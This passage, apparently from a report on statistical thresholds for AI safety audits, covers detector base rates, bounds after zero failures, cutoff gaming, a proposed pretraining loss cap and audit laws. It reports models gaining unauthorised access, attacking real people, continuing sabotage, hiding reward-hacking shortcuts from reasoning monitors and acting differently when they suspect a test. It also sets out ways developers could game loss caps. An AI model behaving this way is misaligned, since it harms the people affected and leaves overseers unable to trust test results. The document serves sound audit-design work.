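where *b* is the base rate. If 5% of models have the fault, the chance is 1.2%. If 30% have it, the chance is 9.2%, although the detector, the cutoff and the verdict are the same.

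A pass at a given cutoff divides the odds of a fault by a fixed number, which is 0.85/0.20 = 4.25 at a cutoff of 0.5. The base rate determines the starting odds.

| Cutoff | A pass divides the odds by | Chance of fault after a pass, base rate 1% | Base rate 5% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.24% | 1.2% | 9.2% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.42% | 2.1% | 15% |

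If 1% of models are unsound, then 99% are sound before anyone runs the detector, and 99.8% of those that pass at 0.5 are sound. The vendor could truthfully advertise the 99.8% figure, but the divisor better shows how much the test contributed.

The divisor depends on the 80% detection rate, which comes from planted faults, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. If the detector caught only 40% of natural faults, a pass at 0.5 would divide the odds of a fault by about 1.4, so a 30% chance of a fault would fall only to 23%.

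### No failures in 300 trials

Many audits run the model itself over and over and count its failures. Suppose the auditor suspects that the coding assistant sabotages one particular customer. She gives it 300 programming tasks under that customer's name, and it inserts no security flaws. As with false alarms among clean models, 300 clean results put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. (If the assistant inserts a flaw with probability *p* on each independent task, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%.)

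After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials give a bound of about 1%. An assistant that failed 1% of the time and did 10,000 tasks a day would insert 100 flaws a day. A bound of one in a million would take about three million clean trials. Rewording the same few tasks helps no more than copying the same planted fault. Ten tasks in 30 wordings each may amount to only ten trials, which would give a bound of 26%.

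Engineers met this problem long ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

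Stopping at the first failure would also make the test poor at catching unreliable systems. If the testers set their limit to reject only 5% of systems that meet the requirement, they would accept a system ten times less reliable about 60% of the time. To cut that false pass rate to about 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which would take an expected 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

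Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program which has run for *t* hours without failing will last another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Someone who tests it for 1,000 hours and then claims that it will probably last a million must have been nearly that confident before the test. An auditor can ask how much of the confidence in any safety claim was likewise there before testing began.

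Neither paper concludes that strict requirements are meaningless. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that one failure per billion hours means about a 10% chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the requirement is not unreasonable for a critical system. But nobody can show by testing alone that software meets it. The aviation target they quote excluded software faults. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but also acknowledges that extreme reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

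AI auditors do have the advantage of speed. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a month in use but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to 16 days. A large developer can afford to run three million short prompts, but probably not three million day-long agent tasks. Someone also has to judge every output. If the judge notices only 80% of the flaws, the bound after 300 clean tasks rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

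When testing turns up a failure, the developer will usually repair the model and resubmit it. The old version's failure-free trials are weaker evidence about the repaired model, because a repair can introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini warn. For a retrained model, it is safer to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero.

A developer might instead point to its track record. If *n* earlier products were all successes, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. AI models raise a further problem, because "success" may only mean that the earlier models passed the same audit.

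Combining several weak tests helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a model with a 30% chance of a fault passes two detectors like the invented one. If they miss faults independently, the chance falls to 2.3%, but if the second always gives the same verdict as the first, it stays at 9.2%. The same problem affects programs written by separate teams, which software engineers once hoped would fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Similarly, a carefully hidden fault is presumably hard for most detectors to catch.

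### Not detected and not there

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The auditor's 300 tasks have 95% power against a model that inserts a flaw once in 100 tasks. The power falls to 26% if the model does so once in 1,000 tasks, and to 3% if it does so once in 10,000. Her clean result is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

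Scientists have a long record of ignoring statistical power. In 1978, Jennie Freiman and three colleagues re-examined 71 clinical trials that had reported no significant benefit, and found that 50 of them had more than a 10% chance of missing a 50% improvement. In 2019, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called in *Nature* for scientists to give up statistical significance. They cited an analysis of 791 articles in five journals, which found that about half still wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect.

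Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. The earlier example of false discoveries assumed that researchers detect every true effect. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, testing at the 5% level with 80% power yields 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. With 20% power, 69% are false. Negative results also become less informative. A non-significant result lowers the chance that a hypothesis is true from 10% to 2.3% at 80% power, but only to 8.6% at 20% power.

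Power calculations assume that the search covered the right material, and it may not have. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

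Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four incidents again and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, partly because the known incidents served as a check on the method. But with a sample of only four, all of them found, the 95% interval for the detection rate starts at 51%. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the check shows little about how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

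How much a result of zero shows depends on the number of attempts. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage research and measured how often they continued. Claude Mythos Preview continued 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 continued 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Zero in 100 attempts would still be compatible with a rate of 3%, but zero in 1,000 would rule it out. UK AISI urged caution because its tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour and models are getting better at recognising tests.

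### Tests that differ from use

Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. An AI model may also behave differently if it suspects that it is being tested.

Models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easier to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技.

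A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic's audits used interpretability tools to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

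This gap matters a lot for the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model passes all 300 runs but suspects a test in 288 of them (96%). In the worst case, it passed those 288 only because it suspected a test. That leaves 12 informative runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 22%. This worst case is surely too pessimistic for most models. If only 43% of the runs were uninformative, the bound would be 1.7%. The 22% and 1.7% bounds both assume that the remaining runs resemble ordinary use, which they may not.

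Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe". It helps to test for this awareness directly, because a model that can't tell a test from real use can't hold back its bad behaviour until real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish the test scenarios from real deployment.

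A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a pass much more than it weakens a fail. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

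A model's responses may also depend on who seems to be asking. In August 2026 the research lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through an email address and a short memory file. A quarter were well-known AI figures, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

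With the well-known AI figures, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence dropped by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tested her name on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than with an ordinary user. In the main experiment, Claude's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would rarely notice.

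These shifts are mostly small, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. But they worry that many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and so would miss behaviour that depends on a real identity. Checking one famous name isn't enough either. When they repeated the full experiment on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the largest shift was for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Askell ranked 45th. The coding assistant in the running example is an extreme case of the same problem because it sabotages only one customer, so 300 tasks under any other name would have no power to detect the sabotage.

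An audit may also test the wrong version of a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the final model could not have caught several recent incidents, which arose earlier in development. A pass for the released model doesn't cover the versions that the company's own staff were using months earlier.

### Reporting a pass

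An honest report of a pass gives the score, its interval, the smallest fault the test could have caught, and the conditions it covered.

The score matters because a narrow pass is weaker evidence than a comfortable one. At a 5% base rate, a model that passes the hypothetical detector with a score between 0.3 and 0.5 is about seven times as likely to have the fault as one that scores below 0.3. Reporting only "pass" would hide this difference. The interval shows whether the verdict could easily have been different. If repeated runs put a model's score at 0.46, plus or minus 0.06, auditors should report that the interval includes the 0.5 cutoff.

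An auditor who finds nothing needs to know how often her method misses faults to work out the smallest fault she would probably have found. In a study of models that cheat on evaluations, UK AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many cases it missed. It then presented its counts as lower bounds.

The conditions behind a pass include the auditor's access and independence as well as the prompts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states at the top that this review for METR was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It adds that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, and that it made no redactions.

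For the coding assistant, a report might read as follows (all details are invented):

> The assistant completed 300 separate programming tasks under the name of one real customer, and the monitor found no inserted security flaws. The monitor catches about 80% of known flaws, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1.2% per task. If the assistant inserted flaws at that rate, the test had a 95% chance of catching at least one, but if it inserted them once in 1,000 tasks, the chance was only 21%. The assistant's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 120 of the 300 runs, and the auditor doesn't know whether this changed its behaviour. Excluding those runs raises the bound to 2.1%. The auditor tested only the release version, only in Python, and only with this customer's name. The developer chose the customer and saw this report before publication, but did not change it.

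## How cutoffs are gamed and what limits it

Gaming a cutoff means raising a score past it without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, a developer who runs a test ten times and submits the best result can turn a fail into a pass without changing the model. An auditor can rarely detect gaming in a single case, because a score that wasn't gamed may also land just past the cutoff. But when thousands of people face the same cutoff, gaming shows up as a surplus of scores that only just pass.

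### Scores that pile up at the cutoff

E. J. Masicampo and Daniel Lalande (2012) collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three leading psychology journals. They expected the number of values to decline smoothly as p rose, but all three journals had far more values immediately below 0.05 than the rest of the curve predicted.

Chris Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) looked for this pattern in 258,050 results from eight psychology journals and found it was weaker. Only three of the journals had a bump below 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers recalculated the p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. They also found clear evidence of incorrect rounding, such as reporting 0.054 as 0.05. So part of the excess in psychology may come from how authors report results rather than how they analyse data.

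Economics gives stronger evidence. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2016) examined 50,000 tests from three top journals and found a dip in p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and a surplus just below 0.05. The surplus made up 10% to 20% of the barely significant results. If journals had only been rejecting insignificant results, p-values would have been scarce everywhere above 0.05. Brodeur and colleagues infer that researchers who got a p-value of perhaps 0.15 tried other versions of the analysis until one was significant. In a later study of over 21,000 tests, Brodeur and two colleagues found the problem much worse for instrumental variables than for randomised trials. Instrumental variables are a way of inferring causes without an experiment, and they leave the researcher many choices.

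The reliability cutoff of 0.70 that researchers took from Nunnally has had a similar effect. Ian Hussey and colleagues studied Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of reliability, using more than 30,000 values from general psychology articles, 89,000 from organisational psychology and 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. They found an excess of values at 0.70 that they judged no justifiable practice could explain.

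Medical researchers often call a prediction model "good" or "excellent" when the area under its ROC curve (AUC) reaches 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Nicole White and colleagues (2023) extracted 306,888 AUC values from the abstracts of medical papers and found clearly more than expected just above each of these thresholds and fewer than expected just below.

Much of this could happen without misconduct. Editors prefer clear results, so weak ones may never be published. An author who has fitted several prediction models will naturally report the best one in the abstract, the only part White and colleagues read. A questionnaire developer may drop a badly worded question because it lowers alpha, which is normal practice, and stop once alpha reaches 0.70. But some of that improvement is due to chance in that sample and won't recur in the next one.

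The surplus is also weak evidence about any single result. By Brodeur's figures, at least 80% of the barely significant results in those economics journals are not part of it. An auditor who sees a score just past the cutoff should ask how many other scores there were, but shouldn't reject the score just because it is close to the cutoff.

### How small choices add up

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how a researcher's ordinary choices can produce false positives. They simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with 20 participants per group. They then simulated a researcher who tried several analyses and reported any that reached p < 0.05.

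| What the researcher could choose | Share of null experiments that "worked" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take participants' gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four of these | 60.7% |

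Each choice alone looks harmless and at most about doubles or triples the error rate. Together they multiply the number of possible analyses, and each analysis is another chance to pass. A stricter cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With all four choices open, 21.5% of the experiments still reached p < 0.01, about 21 times the 1% expected at that cutoff.

The researchers also produced a false positive with real people. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be almost a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.04). To get this result, the researchers checked the data after every session with no fixed stopping point, left out a third group, and adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

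Researchers can choose the cutoff itself, and that choice can change the result. In *Dichotomization*, Heavner, Phillips and colleagues (2010) split 19,340 American adults into a heavier and a lighter group by body mass index and compared their odds of high cholesterol. The heavier group had 1.9 times the odds when the split was at 23.79, but only 1.1 times when it was at 31.38. Even the two official cutoffs, 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity, gave 1.7 and 1.2. A reader who sees only one figure can't tell whether the researcher tried other cutoffs.

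AI audits leave at least as much room for gaming. A researcher who wants a circuit to reach 95% can choose the ablation, the prompts, the size of the circuit, and whether to score probabilities or logits. In one invented example, changing only the score lowered a circuit's result from 95% to 67%.

Repeating a noisy test has the same effect. Suppose a model must score below 0.5 on the hidden-behaviour detector to pass, and its scores average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs (invented figures). The model passes a single run 12% of the time. A developer who runs the detector ten times and reports only the lowest score gets a pass 71% of the time.

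### When training does the gaming

A cutoff can be gamed without anyone intending it. Training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward, and a model that hides a fault may earn as much reward as one that no longer has it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut is a way of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

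This model would have passed an audit rule that required openly discussed shortcuts to fall by half, even though its reasoning had become a worse guide to its behaviour. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case comes from one mistake in one run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. It is less surprising that the reasoning became a worse guide, because the penalty applied only to shortcuts visible in the text.

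A low score on a detector is much weaker evidence that the fault it looks for is absent once a developer has used that detector to train a model or to choose among candidate models. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer used the detector, and keep at least one detector that played no part in development.

### Capping pretraining loss

In November and December 2026, researchers argued publicly about whether a cutoff for a model's loss after pretraining would hold up under this kind of pressure. No such cutoff exists yet. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

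In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures and argued that developers should use them to compare models and set shared safety standards. He calls the loss "log-perplexity". Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and he expects further transformative ones when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about one half.

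He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He doesn't say how well the successor would have to work, so the condition for lifting the limits has no number yet.

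There may be little time to agree on a cutoff. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the old rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

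#### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. ("Won't work", in the headline of Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, is stronger than that.)

The most important drawback of loss is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

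| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly identical, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

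Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI relied too much on pretraining scale while companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So a limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, with GPT-4.5 as the main exception.

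Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's capability score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a cap (95% interval 35% to 75%).

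Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result transfers to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. The slowdown may be smaller than that, because the companies in his sample were free to improve their pretraining, whereas companies under a cap would presumably move staff and chips to reinforcement learning. Kaplan also expects this shift, and worries that developers would build smaller pretrained models and then optimise them harder, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

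A limit on loss might still be a reasonable way to protect monitoring, even though it is a poor way to limit capability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. If so, loss tracks this danger, which is one Pachocki cares about, better than it tracks overall capability. o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, largely because it reasoned at length in text that a monitor could read.

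#### How a developer could cheat

Most cutoffs give people a reason to make a system look better. A loss cap would do the opposite, because a model complies as long as its loss stays high. Kaplan says that developers could game such a cap, and others have suggested how.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. A less extreme change can also raise the loss substantially. Suppose a model normally gives a common token a probability of one half when that token is correct, and is changed to give it one in a million. If the token makes up 1% of the test text, the loss rises by 0.13. That would offset about six years of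 improvement at the pre-2026 rate, and further training could quickly undo the change.

A trick this crude would be easy to spot, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. They say that either the rule depends on companies' good faith or competent auditors must read the training code and data. The auditors might also need to train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. It would sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to use data that happens to raise the loss on the test text.

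Loss per token is hard to compare across companies, even if everyone is honest, because their models may use different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). A model whose tokenizer produces more tokens divides the same total loss by a larger number. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.83 and 0.67 (invented figures), so only the second falls below a cutoff of 0.70.

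In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic sooner. Defenders of the proposal answered that the adjustment is easy. They seem to be right, since auditors can divide by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov's losses already correct for the tokenizer. Davidmanheim also objects that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to ask for a fair rule.

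The commenters under that post disagree about how easily loss can be gamed. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could surely raise a model's loss while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that it would be simple to deliberately make a model do worse on a known text, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game. Both think a limit that covers only pretraining is inadequate.

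#### Would it still help?

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a cap would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development. Their greatest concern is an "overhang", in which companies keep discovering better training methods that they aren't allowed to use at full scale. If the cap were lifted or broken, or if someone stole the discoveries, capabilities could jump much of the way back to the original trend. They answer that the delay still provides extra time, and that the cap might be lifted only gradually. Obvious gaming would probably come to light, and the companies could then amend the standard.

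That assessment seems fair if a third party does the measuring, but Pachocki's post doesn't provide for that. The undefined milestone may be a bigger weakness than the letter Z. It is a second cutoff, because reaching it ends the restriction, and companies losing money by waiting would have a strong incentive to declare it met.

### Fixing the test before the result

The most direct remedy for flexible choices is to make them before anyone sees a score. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things had also changed, including the standard treatments that new drugs were compared with, but the fall from 57% to 8% is hard to explain unless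 researchers' loss of flexibility in choosing the outcome played a part.

Registration has to be specific to have this effect. Brodeur and colleagues later gathered 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals. Trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less sign of p-hacking, but trials that were only registered looked much like unregistered ones. For the hidden-behaviour detector, a plan that only set a cutoff of 0.5 would leave the developer free to choose the prompts and the number of runs. A useful plan also fixes those and specifies how to handle crashed runs and missing results.

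When nobody can justify a single cutoff in advance, the researcher can publish the result at every plausible one. Heavner and colleagues recommend plotting the odds ratio against the cutoff, so that readers can see whether the reported ratio is typical. Two researchers proposed this plot in 1991, but others then used it to pick the cutoff that gave the most impressive result. After a critic objected in 1994, researchers virtually abandoned it. An auditor could avoid that misuse by fixing the official cutoff first and publishing the plot afterwards.

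### Secret items and several metrics

Developers can't prepare a model for specific questions they haven't seen, so MLCommons keeps about half of the 24,000 AILuminate prompts private and releases the rest for practice. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a well-known public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the public ones, though the leading models of the time scored only slightly lower.

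Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated testing. A developer who hosts the model during the test can read the prompts, and can use even a bare score to work out whether its last change helped. Auditors can slow this down by limiting the number of attempts, reporting only pass or fail until the audit is over, and replacing questions regularly. Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

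If an audit uses a loss cap, keeping the test text secret would prevent a developer from sabotaging predictions on that text. It wouldn't stop the letter Z trick, which raises the loss on almost any English text. Catching that trick requires a different measurement, such as a capability test after further training.

According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to combine three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Third-party auditors inside the companies would verify them. A developer who suppressed the loss would still have to do badly on the capability score, which is a bigger sacrifice if customers are to get the same model. But a model can underperform on a capability test, and METR's estimate of the research speed-up at Anthropic ranged widely, from about 1.3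 to 3.

How the metrics are combined matters as much as which ones are chosen. If a system must pass three independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a sound system will fail at least one 14% of the time. If the developer may choose which of the three to report, adding tests makes passing easier, just as measuring extra outcomes made false positives more likely in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. The rule should therefore name every metric and require the developer to report each one.

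Companies may also try to escape a limit by relabeling or adjusting their projects so that its definitions no longer cover them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a limit on the computation that companies use to make AI more capable, and it is meant to work even if companies try this. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety work. As a compromise, they allow exceptions and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters.

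### Looking for clusters

An organisation that collects many audit results can check whether scores pile up just on the passing side of a cutoff, as they did at 0.05 and 0.70. Suppose 20 models score within 0.05 of the detector's cutoff. If honest scores are spread roughly evenly over that narrow range, about 10 should pass. The chance of 15 or more passing would be only 2%, so 15 passes would be a reason to look into how developers prepared for the test.

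With so few cases, the check often misses gaming. If gaming raised the expected number of passes from 10 to 12, a count of 15 or more would still be unlikely. Few developers build frontier models, so a check on whole models could take years to detect gaming. The check works better for items that are more numerous, such as circuits or feature descriptions. It also doesn't show who gamed the cutoff, and developers who know about it can try to avoid detection by passing by a wider margin.

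### Making a bad submission unprofitable

All these remedies are meant to stop a developer from gaming the test. An auditor can also set the cutoff so that a developer that knows its model is bad has no reason to submit it.

Aleksey Tetenov (2016), in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing*, worked this out for drug approval. A company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it pays for the trial. Let *V* be what approval is worth to the company, *C* the cost of applying, and *q* the chance that a bad product passes. The company's expected profit from submitting a bad product is

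*qV* − *C*

which is negative whenever *q* is less than *C*/*V*. If passing is worth $1 billion and applying costs $10 million, a false-pass chance under 1% makes it unprofitable to submit a bad model. At the conventional 5%, the same submission would bring in $50 million on average for an outlay of $10 million.

Tetenov puts the break-even level at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, because such trials are expensive compared with the profits. The usual limit is much stricter, but it could still be too lax for a very profitable drug, so no single level deters everyone.

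*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea by letting the reward grow with the evidence. An AI regulator might allow a limited release after a moderately strong result and a full release only after a very strong one. Suppose a bad model has a 4.5% chance of a limited release worth $100 million and a 0.5% chance of a full release worth $1 billion. The developer's expected reward is $9.5 million, just under the $10 million cost of applying. Developers with good models can still expect to profit, and they don't all have to meet the strictest standard before releasing anything.

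AI audits fit the theory less well than drug trials do, because running a detector costs very little compared with the value of a release. With a cost of $100,000 and a value of $1 billion, *q* would have to be below one in 10,000. Even at a cutoff of 0.3, the hidden-behaviour detector passes 5% of the planted models, which is far above that limit.

An auditor could require a deposit that the developer forfeits if the model fails. With a 5% false-pass chance, a $10 million submission cost and a $1 billion prize, any deposit above about $42 million makes submitting a bad model unprofitable on average. A sound model fails 40% of the time at that cutoff, so its developer would forfeit about $17 million on average, which is small compared with an expected gain of $600 million from passing. A small company might not be able to afford the deposit.

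The calculation also assumes that the developer pays for every attempt. If one $10 million fee covered five independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass would be 4.9% and a bad submission would be profitable again. No deposit deters a developer who believes that a faulty model is sound. For those cases, the auditor still has to work out a cutoff from the costs of error, and should use the stricter of the two cutoffs.

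## Writing thresholds into audit rules

Legislators and companies have recently agreed on many rules for AI audits, and none of the main ones sets a score that a model must reach. The numbers in these rules determine which companies the rules cover, how quickly they must report an accident and how large a fine can be. Most of the rules leave the pass threshold to the developer.

| Rule | Outside audit | Who chooses the pass threshold |
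|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 53 | Not required | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary | The auditor proposes its own metrics |
| California AB 1405 | Not required, but auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody |
| Virginia HB 797 | Orders a study only | Nobody |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Usually, with exceptions | The developer |
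| White House accord | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Each company |

### What the current rules require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties and describe any "material deviations", but the act doesn't define either phrase.

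One of those duties is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, but the developer chooses them. A developer that follows a lax threshold should therefore get a clean audit, while one that misses its own strict threshold can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. This gives a cautious company lawyer some reason to recommend a loose or vague threshold, though it may not be a very strong one, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers.

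The developer can also change the threshold. It must publish a justification within 30 days of any "material modification" to its framework, but the act doesn't forbid it from changing the threshold after seeing a model's score. It may not always be clear which changes are material. Anthropic, for example, described its 2026 rewording of the CB-2 weapons threshold as a clarification.

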